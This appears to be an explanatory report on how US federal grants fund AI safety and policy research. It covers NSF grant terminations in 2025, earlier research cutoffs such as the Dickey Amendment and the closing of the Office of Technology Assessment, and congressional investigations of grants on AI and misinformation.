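# Public funding for AI safety and policy research under political pressure against regulation

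## How public money reaches AI safety and policy research

Governments, along with foundations and companies, fund research on whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems are safe, whom they harm and how the law should treat them. Much of the US government's money goes to universities as grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university computer science and social science. Some stays inside government, where the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, runs a centre that tests AI systems. Politicians who oppose regulating AI have reason to watch publicly funded research, because its findings are often used to argue for regulation. They can also influence it, because they control the budget and the agencies.

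In early 2025, President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI safety and signed one aimed at lowering regulatory barriers, as Bateyko and Levy (2025) recount in *One Bad NOFO?*, a study of how federal agencies write their grant policies. That spring, NSF began terminating research grants before their scheduled end dates.

### What the research is, and why it bears on regulation

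AI safety research is technical work to make AI systems reliable, controllable and hard to misuse, including tests for dangerous abilities. In one NSF-funded project at the University of Virginia, researchers construct rare but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, then use them to make the software more robust. AI harms research covers the damage AI does to people and institutions, such as biased decisions, deception and false information. AI policy research is about which laws, standards or public institutions should govern the technology.

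Most people who do this work are not lobbying, but legislators can use what they produce. Once a test exists that catches failures in self-driving software, a regulator can require manufacturers to pass it. Evidence of harm is more directly useful to legislators. *SoK* (Feigenbaum and Weitzner, 2025), a survey of research that joins computer science and law, describes a well-known paper by Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst on software that helps decide whom to hire or admit. Such software learns from past decisions and often inherits the prejudices of the people who made them. Barocas and Selbst examined this problem under US anti-discrimination law and found gaps that would be hard to close.

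Not all of the findings favour more rules, and opponents of AI regulation could cite some of them. Feigenbaum and Weitzner also describe a paper by Sarah Scheffler, who argued that state laws forcing websites to check visitors' ages would seriously damage privacy and security. Kristof Meding and Christoph Sorge concluded that the definition of a "deep fake" in the European Union's AI Act is too unclear for companies to know when they comply.

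### From appropriation to award

A federal grant starts with two kinds of law. An authorisation creates an agency or programme and sets its task, and an appropriation funds it for a year. Congress can cut the appropriation without giving a reason, or attach a rider, a clause that forbids some use of the money. The president can veto the bill. When Congress is late with appropriations, it passes a stopgap. Agencies are now operating under one signed on 2 September, which keeps them at fiscal 2026 funding levels through 11 December 2026, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

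Congress seldom picks the researchers. Most research money is distributed through discretionary grants, for which the agency chooses the recipients, usually by competition. (With formula grants, a formula in law determines who receives the money and how much.) The agency publishes a call for proposals that states what it wants, who may apply, how it will judge applicants, and what recipients may not do with the money.

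Bateyko and Levy, who collected more than 40,000 of these calls for grant applications, think outsiders underrate them. An agency can rarely add new rules once a grant is running, so it has the most control when it writes the call. In one of their examples, housing officials bought security cameras with federal crime-prevention grants and used them to watch their own tenants. The grant terms did not forbid this, so the housing department could not stop it, but it banned automated surveillance in its later grants. An agency can also use a call's terms to narrow a field of research, or it can issue no call at all. Outsiders are probably least likely to notice research being stopped at this stage, because nobody has applied yet, so the agency sends no refusals and gives no reasons.

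Proposals go through merit review, in which experts assess them before the agency decides. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for AI safety proposals, describes the usual process. A programme officer, a specialist on NSF's staff, sends each proposal to reviewers, usually three to ten people from outside the agency. The reviewers judge its potential to advance knowledge (intellectual merit) and to benefit society (broader impacts). Since December 2025, NSF has required at least two reviewers, one of whom may be an NSF employee, according to its *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025).

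Reviewers only advise. The programme officer makes a recommendation and a division director acts on it. Rejected applicants get the reviews, without the reviewers' names, and an explanation of the decision.

NSF can also return a proposal without completing the review. It used to do this mainly when a proposal broke the formal rules or did not answer the call. NSF (2025) said in guidance it updated through the summer that it was now returning proposals that did not align with its priorities, sometimes after the written reviews had arrived.

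A favourable recommendation goes to a grants officer, who reviews the proposal's business, financial and policy aspects. Only the grants officer can commit NSF to pay, so a professor who hires someone because a programme officer was encouraging does so at her own risk. Cobb (2026) reports in *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* that NSF's draft of a new grant manual would add a review by senior leadership at this stage.

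### Yearly instalments and early endings

NSF has long made two types of grant. With a standard grant, it commits the money for the whole project at the start. With a continuing grant, it commits money for an initial period, usually a year, and says it intends to fund later periods if money is available and the work goes well.

The later instalments are fairly safe in normal times. According to *Chapter VI* of NSF's grant manual, which covers awards, the programme officer releases each instalment after approving the project's annual report. NSF may pay less than it indicated if funding for the field changes or a major new opportunity arises, but staff must justify the reduction in writing and managers must approve it. The manual describes such reductions as rare. Still, the instalments are subject to "availability of funds", so they depend on what Congress appropriates each year.

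An agency can also end a grant outright. The government-wide rules on this come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal spending, and the one that matters most here is section 200.340 of title 2 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *§ 200.340 Termination*, from the government's continuously updated but unofficial online edition of the Code, had four grounds in August 2026:

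- The recipient has broken the terms of the award.
- The agency and the recipient agree to stop.
- The recipient gives the award up.
- The agency acts under the award's own terms and conditions. These may include, as far as the law authorises it, the case where an award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities".

The last of these requires only that the agency decide the project no longer fits what it wants to fund, even if there has been no misconduct, failure or consent.

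OMB's *Guidance for Grants and Agreements* (2020) revised the section on terminating awards and put the change into force on 13 August, three months before most of the accompanying revisions. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 200.340 Termination* (2023), an agency could cite its priorities as a ground for ending an award "to the greatest extent authorized by law", and this power was not tied to the award's terms. The current text ties it to the terms of the individual award, which must set out every termination provision clearly. A researcher can therefore argue that an agency may not cite its priorities unless her award allows it to. That argument is weaker against NSF, because *Chapter XII* of its manual, which covers disputes, repeats the older wording, and sections of the manual become part of an award when the award's conditions refer to them.

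Neither version makes clear whether an agency must judge a grant by the priorities it held when it made the award or can apply a new administration's priorities to old grants.

The agency must give written notice, which "should" include its reasons under the neighbouring sections of the eCFR. It must also let the recipient object, but only if it is acting against them for noncompliance. NSF's manual lists termination orders among the decisions that a recipient may ask it to review within 30 days. But in its 2025 guidance, NSF refused to consider appeals against terminations for agency priorities, on the ground that it had alleged no deficiency and so there was nothing to dispute. Perversely, a university can therefore contest a termination inside NSF only if the agency accuses it of breaking the rules.

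OMB proposed rewriting the grant rules in May 2026. Congress has barred it from finalizing the new rules before 11 December, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026).

How an agency can end funding also depends on the funding's legal form. A grant supports work that serves a public purpose, with little agency involvement. A cooperative agreement has the same purpose, but agency staff take a substantial part in the work. Section 200.340 covers the termination of both. Different rules apply to contracts, through which the government buys goods or services for its own use. An agency may end a contract simply because it believes that doing so is in the government's interest, as University of Washington's *Closeout & Termination Costs* explains. The contractor can appeal, and can claim reasonable cancellation charges and losses on staff commitments that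 it cannot cancel. A contract is therefore at least as easy to end as a grant, but the contractor has a clearer claim to compensation than a grant recipient does.

### A three-year grant that stops after month 14

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a university wins a three-year NSF grant of $600,000 to pay a postdoctoral researcher and two doctoral students. It spends the money evenly, at about $16,700 a month. After month 14, NSF ends the grant because the agency's priorities have changed. The team has spent about $233,000 and loses the remaining $367,000 or so, 61% of the total.

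The university can usually recover a little, because federal rules still let it charge costs that arise after the termination if they come from commitments it had properly made beforehand, and not in anticipation of the termination. Michigan State University's *Cost Guidance Upon Award Termination* treats a doctoral student's pay, benefits and tuition as chargeable to the end of the semester if the university cannot move her to other work. For staff, it counts the contractual notice period, typically 30 to 60 days. Purdue University's *Guidelines for Grant Terminations*, last updated in May 2026, similarly cover students to the end of the term and staff according to the notice and separation pay they are due.

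If month 14 ends in October, then on the most generous reading NSF would pay for the whole team for two more months, until the semester ends and the postdoc's notice runs out. That would cover about $33,000 and leave a loss of around $333,000.

The university might not get even that. In its 2025 guidance, NSF told universities that the final costs they claimed should date from before the termination. The University of Washington reads NSF's termination notices as also allowing the small cost of preparing the final reports. Michigan State warns its staff that it cannot guarantee reimbursement for any cost on its list, and that the department must cover whatever the agency refuses.

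However, most of the $367,000 would have paid for 22 months of work not yet done, which will not happen unless the university finds other money. A professor with tenure keeps her salary. The postdoc's job ends after the notice period if no other grant can fund it, and the students need new funding by January, perhaps from teaching or a project on a different subject.

NSF could have saved more money with a continuing grant that paid $200,000 a year. It would have kept $400,000 by withholding the second instalment after month 12, without needing the termination clause.

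### How much money there is

The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme is the easiest part of this spending to measure. NSF launched it in February 2023 with two private partners, the Good Ventures Foundation and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose focus areas include the risks of advanced AI. The call offered $20 million over fiscal years 2023 and 2024, for about nine awards a year. Smaller projects could get up to $800,000 over three years, and larger ones, which had to include experiments on an actual system, up to $1.5 million over four.

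Applicants had to define "safe" for their system in plain English, name the conditions under which the system would be safe, and show how they would prove or test this. NSF wanted work on silent failures as well as crashes, including cases of systems "competently achieving unintended objectives". It ruled out projects that would improve safety only as a by-product of better accuracy.

Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million, a quarter of the planned total. People may suspect that a private donor to a public programme picks the winners, so NSF limited the partners' role in its call for proposals. The partners could observe the review process and read the reviews without the reviewers' names, but NSF alone made the decisions. The partners' employees could not take part in any proposal.

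NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) programme made its first awards in 2023, funding eleven projects with a total of $10.9 million. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes two that went to the University of Pennsylvania. Most of the eleven projects dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or the learning methods behind them, while two dealt with generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. The second and last application deadline was in January 2024, and NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* page now lists the programme as archived. That label alone is not evidence of political interference, because NSF had originally announced only two years of funding.

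About $10 million a year is small by NSF's standards. The agency's computing directorate, which ran the programme, has a budget of roughly $1 billion a year, so the programme accounted for about 1% of it. NSF's total appropriation for fiscal 2026 is $8.75 billion (Griffin, 2026, *NSF's Quietest Earthquake*).

Some larger published figures cover much more than AI safety and policy research. Bateyko and Levy put federal discretionary grant obligations across all subjects at $239.5 billion in 2024. They also cite a national commission's proposal to raise the non-defence budget for AI research from $8 billion in 2024 to $32 billion in 2026. The proposal was a target for all AI research, most of which has nothing to do with safety or regulation.

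Federal spending records don't show how much money goes to research on AI safety, harms and policy. Bateyko and Levy searched 40,514 funding calls for terms such as "machine learning" and found at least one in 633 of them. After checking each by hand, they kept 407. Some of those calls paid for research on AI, while others only encouraged recipients to use it. Many of the mentions did not appear in the government's spending records. The search also excluded the defence and intelligence agencies.

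The categories have unclear boundaries even within one programme. NSF's AI safety call excluded research on defending AI systems against attackers, which most people would count as safety. It funded a project at UCLA and the University of Illinois whose stated aims included preventing bias and discrimination, a subject of AI harms research. A study of false information online may be funded through a social science or cybersecurity programme and never mention AI in its title.

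How a project is labeled can determine whether its funding continues. In its 2025 guidance, NSF named AI among the administration's priorities and misinformation among the subjects whose grants it was ending, so a project on AI-generated falsehoods fell into both categories.

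## Earlier cases of research cut off for its policy uses, 1995 to 2020

Between 1995 and 2020, Congress cut off some research because of how people might use it in policy debates. It did so through appropriations, by withholding money or attaching riders. This affected firearm research at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the work of Congress's own Office of Technology Assessment, and political science at the National Science Foundation.

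### The Dickey Amendment

In the mid-1990s the injury-prevention centre at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) spent $2.6 million of its roughly $43 million annual budget on gun violence. In 1993 Arthur Kellermann, a researcher it funded, published a study with colleagues that linked a gun in the home to a higher risk of homicide. Opponents of gun control campaigned to abolish the centre. When that failed, they settled for a clause in CDC's appropriation, as Congressional Digest recounts.

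This rider said that none of CDC's injury-prevention money "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". It is named after Jay Dickey, a Republican representative from Arkansas. In the House debate, printed in the Congressional Record (1996), David Obey, a Democrat on the same committee, said Dickey had first proposed a version meant to end CDC's research on gun control. Obey and a Republican colleague sponsored the milder wording about advocacy instead. They also added a passage to the committee's report that allowed CDC to collect data and said that research should be objective and peer reviewed. Dickey then persuaded the committee to move the $2.6 million to a programme that trained health workers for underserved areas. The rider became law in *Public Law 104-208* (1996), which President Clinton signed on 30 September. In the final version, Congress redirected the $2.6 million to research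 on brain injuries.

Dickey told the House that the issue was "federally funded political advocacy". He accused CDC of treating guns as a germ while ignoring what he considered the root causes of crime, including poverty, gangs, the drug trade and welfare dependency. He also cited critics at the Harvard and Columbia medical schools who considered the research too biased and error-ridden to count as science. Bob Barr of Georgia objected specifically to a newsletter, partly funded by CDC, that had recommended picketing and lobbying. CDC's director had agreed with him that this was improper. Other members thought the Justice Department already did the same research. The lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, NRA-ILA (1999), later objected that CDC studied only the risks of owning guns and never the benefits, such as self-defence.

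Supporters of the research replied that it had passed three official reviews and that no other agency treated guns as a health problem. Barr's complaint is hard to dismiss, since a health agency should not pay for lobbying, but it justifies only the rider, not the removal of the research money.

### Why a ban on advocacy stopped research

After Congress tightened the wording for fiscal 2003, CDC told researchers in its *Letter to Grantees* that they could still collect data, study how to prevent firearm injuries and publish the results, but could not use the money to promote specific legislation. CDC also warned them not to "give the appearance" of doing so. A researcher who found that guns in the home raise the risk of death would find it hard to avoid that appearance, because readers will draw the policy conclusion for themselves. In *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before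 and After Congressional Action*, Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues describe both CDC officials and researchers as uncertain about what they could study.

CDC had little reason to test the limit. Congress had just taken away all the money CDC spent on gun research, and the injury centre could next lose the roughly $40 million it still had for work on car crashes, fires and falls. Mark Rosenberg, who ran the centre, told Greenberg (2018, *Spending bill's gun research line*) that the message was "If you do research on guns, we can make your life miserable." CDC still funded some firearm studies for a short while, but the funding plummeted after Rosenberg lost his job in 1999.

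By 2011 Congress had extended language similar to the rider's to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of medical research, according to *Frozen Funding on Firearm Research*. In 2015 House Republicans wrote in a committee report that the rider should prevent even the collection of data that could be used "in any manner" to limit access to guns. As Greenberg notes, this went beyond the text of the rider, but the Republicans who wrote the report also controlled CDC's budget.

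### How much research was lost

The CDC's funding for preventing gun injuries fell by 96%, to less than $100,000 a year, according to *Can Big Media Data Revolutionarize Gun Violence Prevention?* (2016).

The effect on publications was slower and is harder to interpret. Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, measured US articles on gun violence as a share of all articles in the clinical, life and social sciences. The share grew by about 18% a year from 1984 to 1996, showed no clear trend until 2002, and then fell by about 8% a year until 2011, a total drop of more than half. After that it grew by about 20% a year.

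The break in 1996 fits the rider well, but federal funding can't have been the only influence, because the recovery began two years before President Obama told health agencies to resume the research and almost a decade before Congress appropriated new money for it.

Another often-quoted measure comes from Stark and Shah, who estimated how much research funding each leading cause of death would get if funding followed mortality (MPR News, 2017). Gun violence had received $22 million, or 1.6% of the predicted $1.4 billion, and had 4.5% of the predicted publications. The gap shows how neglected the subject was, though the rider may not explain all of it.

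John Lott, a gun researcher who heads the Crime Prevention Research Center, disputes the usual account. In *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms* (2019), he told a House subcommittee that it was "an article of faith" that the gun lobby had prevented research. He is right that research never stopped altogether. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research* that the Justice Department's research institute funded it throughout.

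But the Justice Department's institute funds different research than health agencies do. Carlson and James (2022) read the abstracts of gun violence projects that three agencies outside CDC funded between 1996 and 2016, and found that most treated guns as a crime problem. More people die in gun suicides than in gun homicides, but a crime agency has little reason to study suicide. Lin and colleagues examined publications from 1985 to 2022 and found that 57% of those funded by health agencies dealt with suicide, compared with 7% of those funded by the institute. The rider therefore probably changed which questions researchers studied, as well as how many researchers studied gun violence.

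### How the money came back

Obama's January 2013 directive, issued after the Sandy Hook school shooting, had little effect by itself. CDC hesitated, and Congress refused the $10 million he requested. In 2018 Congress stated that CDC had the authority to study the causes of gun violence, but again provided no new money. In December 2019 it finally gave CDC and NIH $12.5 million each for fiscal 2020, Good Morning America reported. Over the next three years the two agencies together awarded about $50 million a year, according to Lin and colleagues.

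By then, Dickey himself had come to support the research. His rider is still in force, and in *Stop Funding Anti Gun Research*, Gun Owners of America accuses both agencies of breaking it.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise its committees on the likely effects of new technologies. Its governing board had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. OTA produced about 750 reports and papers over its lifetime, and its budget peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

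For fiscal 1996, Congress gave the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) $3.6 million "to carry out the orderly closure" of the office, which had no funding after February 1996. Congress did not forbid any kind of research, and it never repealed the law that set up OTA.

Republicans had won both chambers in the 1994 elections and wanted a smaller government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for Congress's own budget, said he had found "serious duplication" between OTA and two other congressional agencies, the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office. He praised OTA's "invaluable service" but said its professionals could do the same work elsewhere. The Senate Republican Policy Committee also thought the Congressional Research Service could take over many of OTA's duties, according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*.

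Some conservatives had distrusted OTA for years. In the 1980s it published sceptical work on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused part of the office of caring more about discrediting the plan than about balance, and Senator Jesse Helms called its work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". This distrust probably made OTA easier to close. Still, OTA's closure is the least clear of these cases of research being punished for its conclusions. Republicans were cutting government broadly that year, and even OTA's admirers complained that its reports often arrived after Congress had decided.

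The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had supporters in both parties. Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving most of OTA's money and analysts to the Congressional Research Service, and Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative, supported him. Senate appropriators objected that the move would harm the research service, and it never happened. OTA was vulnerable because it worked mainly for committee chairs and its own board, so few other people had anything to lose when it closed.

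The General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office, later took up some of OTA's work and published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to restart OTA, but the final appropriation included nothing for it.

### The Coburn Amendment

Tom Coburn, a Republican senator from Oklahoma, considered political science a low priority for NSF. Higher Ed Dive reported that in March 2013 he sent the agency's director a list of grants he called a waste of taxpayers' money, several of them in political science. He cited studies of presidential power and of public attitudes toward the Senate filibuster as examples of work with little promise.

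Senator Tom Coburn's original proposal would have ended NSF's political science funding, about $10 million, and given $7 million of it to the National Cancer Institute. The Monkey Cage's *Political Science, NSF Funding, and the National Interest* (2013) describes the compromise he then reached with Democratic Senator Barbara Mikulski. NSF could fund a political science project only if the NSF director certified it as "promoting national security or the economic interests of the United States". According to the American Historical Association (2013), NSF also had to publish its reasons for each exception.

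Almost any study of politics can pass that test if the director applies it generously. NSF trained its reviewers to use the new criteria and at first made few other concessions, according to ScienceInsider's *NSF Cedes Little Ground on Political Science Reviews* (2013).

By August, however, NSF had cancelled its autumn round of political science applications. It cited "uncertainty" over its next budget, but scholars blamed politics, The Verge reported. Reinbold, in *In Defense of Political Science Spending*, thought NSF did not want to risk angering Congress. These explanations are compatible, because the uncertainty presumably included whether the rider would also apply to the following year's money.

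The rider lapsed in 2014 because Congress left it out of the next full-year appropriation. Coburn tried to revive it that June with the same wording, but the Senate put the spending bill aside, according to Social Science Space (2014).

### Differences from 2025

CDC and NSF both withheld funding from research that Congress had not forbidden. CDC could lawfully have funded firearm research in every year after 1996, and NSF could have held its autumn grant round and certified the winning proposals. But officials who fund a controversial study risk a hostile hearing and a smaller budget, and they risk very little by funding nothing. A vague rider is therefore most effective against an agency that has other programmes to protect.

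The pressure worked differently in 2025, when NSF's own leadership named misinformation as a subject it would stop funding and cancelled grants it had already awarded. The agency then had less guesswork to do about what it could fund. Researchers had more, and some have since avoided certain words and topics.

Congress made the earlier decisions in bills that its members debated and voted on, and opponents could try to change the wording the next year. NSF, an executive agency, ended grants in 2025 without such a vote. Ending grants this way is quicker but easier to challenge in court, because an agency has to obey the law and the terms of its grants, while Congress is generally free to stop appropriating money.

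OTA's closure is more relevant to small government offices that have few outside beneficiaries to defend them, such as the federal AI testing centre, than to NSF. NSF kept its legal basis and most of its budget in 2025, while individual projects lost their funding.

Riders have one advantage for researchers: they expire unless Congress renews them. Coburn's lasted less than a year. Congress kept renewing Dickey's, and funding returned only after officials had settled on a narrower reading of it and Congress had appropriated money for new work. A terminated grant does not resume when priorities change. A later administration can invite new proposals, but it needs researchers to write them, and the funding gap in firearm research lasted 23 years. When the money returned in 2020, one researcher told the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health that in 25 years they had never advised a doctoral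 student to go into the field.

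## Congressional investigations of AI research grants, 2021 to 2024

Politicians were attacking AI research grants well before NSF ended any of them. Between December 2023 and December 2024, members of Congress and their staff published a letter and three reports about the grants. Members of both parties signed the letter, while Republicans wrote the reports. The complaints in these documents were quite different, though often expressed in the same words.

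### Track F and WiseDex

The first target was a fairly small NSF programme. The agency's Convergence Accelerator pays teams to turn research results into products people can use. In 2021 it opened a competition, called Track F, on trust and authenticity in communication systems. NSF asked for tools, techniques or educational materials that could prevent or reduce "critical threats to our communication systems".

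NSF gave $21 million to 28 teams that year, according to *NSF invests $21 million to tackle 2 complex societal challenges*. Twelve of the teams were in Track F. The other 16 worked on the ocean economy, according to the Moody College of Communication's *Research collaboration with University of Washington selected for National Science Foundation funding*. Track F's share was probably about $9 million, because WiseDex, a Track F project, got $750,000, and 28 awards of that size add up to exactly $21 million. Republican investigators later put the track's total at nearly $40 million, and most of the difference would come from larger awards in a second stage. To compete for those, teams had nine months to interview possible users, build a prototype and pitch it to NSF.

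Researchers at the University of Michigan led WiseDex, which combined the judgement of many people with AI to flag more of the posts that break social media companies' rules against harmful misinformation. The Center for Social Media Responsibility's *WiseDex* explains that trust and safety teams search for these posts by keyword and have few resources to build anything better, even at companies like TikTok and Twitter. The teams therefore enforce the rules unevenly, especially in languages other than English.

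If a platform bans the false claim that an election has moved to Wednesday, a keyword search will find posts that use the expected words but miss paraphrases, slang and most posts in Spanish. WiseDex was an attempt to catch those too. The platform would still write the rule and decide what to do with each post.

The team included Paul Resnick at Michigan, researchers from MIT and the University of Washington, and Benji Loney of the company TrustLab, according to the centre's *CSMR's WiseDex team completes Phase 1 of the NSF Convergence Accelerator*. Their funding ran from October 2021 to September 2022, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Center for Social Media Responsibility awarded NSF Convergence Accelerator grant*. The funding ended 16 months before Congress reported on the project.

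Other Track F teams did not build tools for platforms. Hacks/Hackers led one that prepared resources to help individuals and online communities respond to vaccine hesitancy (NSF, *Analysis and Response for Trust Tool (ARTT)*, 2022). Meedan, a nonprofit that makes software for fact-checkers, worked with FactCheck.org, several universities and a start-up on how misinformation, abuse and hateful content affect underrepresented groups. The project's full name included the phrase "Minority-led Partnerships", so critics could object to it both as content moderation and as a diversity programme.

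### The House Judiciary Committee's reports

On 6 February 2024, the House Judiciary Committee and its Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government published a staff report on Track F. Jim Jordan, an Ohio Republican, chaired both. His staff called the tools censorship. They said NSF had spent nearly $40 million, including $13 million for three universities and a software company, on AI that could censor much faster and on a far greater scale than people can, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. (The "software company" was Meedan.)

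The committee's best evidence was a line from the WiseDex team's pitch to NSF, which offered to take over the difficult "responsibility of censorship" from the platforms. The researchers chose the word "censorship" themselves, and the offer is hard to reconcile with the defence that platforms would make all the hard decisions.

Part of that defence holds up, because no company had to use WiseDex, and a company that did would be enforcing its own rules. The First Amendment restrains the government, but private platforms can generally delete what they like. Calling the funding government censorship therefore means holding NSF responsible for what a company might later do with a tool that NSF helped pay for. That argument is weak when the tool is a prototype, though it would be stronger if officials had chosen which claims to suppress or had pressed platforms to adopt the tool.

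Hours after the report came out, the committee subpoenaed NSF. Jordan wrote to the agency's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, that NSF "has not produced the highest priority documents", according to the Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024). The next day, the senior Democrats on the House Science Committee responded by accusing Jordan of a year-long campaign to intimidate scientists, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee* (2024). They also said that their own committee has exclusive jurisdiction over NSF, though that would not bear on whether the charge was true.

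The Judiciary Committee published its second report in December 2024, between Donald Trump's election and his inauguration. The committee's staff argued that the government was also pressuring AI companies to keep their models from producing certain speech. They wanted federal agencies to stay out of companies' decisions about "misinformation" and "bias", and to stop funding research on content moderation.

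Much of this concerned NIST. The staff objected to its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to help organisations find and reduce the risks of their AI systems, and to its AI Safety Institute, as the federal AI testing centre was then called. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, passed before Biden took office, had directed NIST to write the framework, as MeriTalk reported.

Some Republicans had earlier favored NIST's framework. In January 2023, the Republican chairmen of the House Science and Oversight committees, Frank Lucas and James Comer, sent the White House 17 questions about its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. They complained that the blueprint ran counter to NIST's framework, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *House GOP committee leaders press White House on potential policy conflicts*. They considered the framework sensible guidance and thought the White House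 was confusing it. Less than two years later, Jordan's staff treated the framework as a route to censorship.

Calling the framework voluntary doesn't fully answer the Judiciary staff's concern. Voluntary guidance becomes hard to refuse once large customers or regulators ask for it, and a company that expects this may comply early. The framework also lists fairness "with harmful bias managed" among the qualities of trustworthy AI. For hiring software, that mostly means not rejecting people because of race or sex, which the law often forbids anyway. For a chatbot, it can mean deciding which answers about politics or religion are acceptable. The committee had reason to worry about a federal agency influencing those decisions, but much less reason to worry about a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon. The December report did little to distinguish these cases.

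### The letter about NIST and RAND

A year earlier, members of both parties had made a narrower complaint about the AI Safety Institute, which President Biden had set up by executive order on 30 October 2023. NIST was planning to fund outside research connected with the institute. On 14 December, three Republicans and three Democrats on the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio. Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, led the group, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they asked how NIST would award and oversee the money.

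Members of Congress were worried about NIST's planned research partnership with RAND, a think tank with connections to technology billionaires, the AI industry and effective altruism, a movement whose members have put a lot of money into AI safety research. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that NIST had not announced a competition for the awards. DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023) reported that RAND had also played an important advisory role in shaping the executive order that created the AI safety institute. If the partnership had gone ahead without a competition, RAND could have been paid to carry out part of an order it had advised on.

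The signatories also doubted the quality of AI safety research from outside groups, which they said often "hide behind secrecy". They expected NIST to hold this research to the same standards as other federally funded science. Some secrecy is defensible, since detailed results on how to misuse a model could help people do so. But researchers can let qualified outsiders check such work without publishing all of it.

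A NIST spokesperson replied that the agency was considering a competitive process and had not made a decision. According to technoartistsnews' *Congress Warns Science Agency Over AI Grant To Techlinked Think Tank* (2023), she did not say whether officials had told committee staff on 2 November that they planned to work with RAND.

The letter is the most reasonable of the four documents. Its signatories asked NIST to do roughly what NSF had done earlier that year with Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, an open competition for AI safety grants. They did not ask NIST to drop AI safety research.

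### How Cruz's staff made their list

In October 2024, the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff, who worked for its senior Republican, Ted Cruz of Texas, published a report on 3,483 NSF grants that they said promoted diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "neo-Marxist perspectives about enduring class struggle". The grants were worth $2.05 billion and made up more than a tenth of all the grants NSF had made under Biden.

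The staff downloaded grant descriptions from the government's public spending database and searched them for 699 words and phrases in five categories: status, social justice, gender, race and environmental justice. They then narrowed the results in steps.

| What the staff kept at each step | Grants left |
|---|---|
| All NSF grants awarded from 20 January 2021 to 4 April 2024 | 32,198 |
| Grants with at least one keyword | 29,099 |
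| Grants with more than one keyword | 25,981 |
| Grants that a spreadsheet formula classed as DEI | 12,295 |
| Of these, grants with more than one keyword or phrase | 6,580 |
| Grants left after a search for ambiguous words such as "barrier" and "black" | 3,514 |
| Grants left after staff read 1,461 individually and removed 31 | 3,483 |

The first search caught 90% of everything NSF had funded, because its keywords included words such as "status", "political", "institutional" and "historically". The later filters therefore had to do nearly all the narrowing, but the staff did not publish the spreadsheet formula or define the "true scientific purpose" that could get a grant off the list. They read every grant above $1 million, which covered 62% of the money, but more than 2,000 of the listed grants were never read individually.

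They also reported that such grants grew from 0.29% of those starting in 2021 to 27% of those starting in 2024. A ninetyfold rise in three years should have made them suspicious of the method. Some of the rise may be real, because the Biden administration told science agencies to take diversity into account. But it's hard to believe that almost no NSF grants mentioned women or minorities in 2021, because a 2010 law already gave researchers a reason to mention them. The database may have held fuller descriptions of the later grants.

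That law is central to the rebuttal that House Science Committee Democrats published in April 2025. It requires NSF to judge proposals partly on their broader impacts, and one of the listed goals is to expand the participation of women and underrepresented groups in science. The Senate passed the law by unanimous consent. It passed a renewal the same way while Cruz was a senator, and that renewal became law in January 2017. According to the Democrats, most grants on the list were there because of side activities meant to serve these broader goals. One grant funded research at Villanova University on how fluid around the brain moves during a concussion, and the researchers had also promised outreach for Girl Scouts and a high school academy for underrepresented minorities.

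Other grants were on the list because they used a word in a technical sense. The Democrats found studies of "female" leopard seals and "traumatic" injury, and a computer vision project whose description said neural networks are "strongly biased towards seeing image textures rather than geometric shapes". Here "biased" means that the network relies more on an object's surface than on its outline, which has nothing to do with race or sex. A safety researcher would want to know this about a self-driving car.

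The Democrats' statistics also have flaws. Cruz's staff had removed about 2% of the grants they read. The Democrats applied that rate to the rest and concluded that more than 70 of the listed grants did not belong. By their own method the number should be about 44, because the staff had already removed the 31 they found. Both figures are probably far too low, because they accept the staff's judgement of what counts as a mistake. The Democrats also found that 14% of the descriptions were duplicates. This can happen when several universities share a project and each gets its own grant, so the list contains fewer separate projects than its length suggests, but that doesn't mean the dollar total is wrong.

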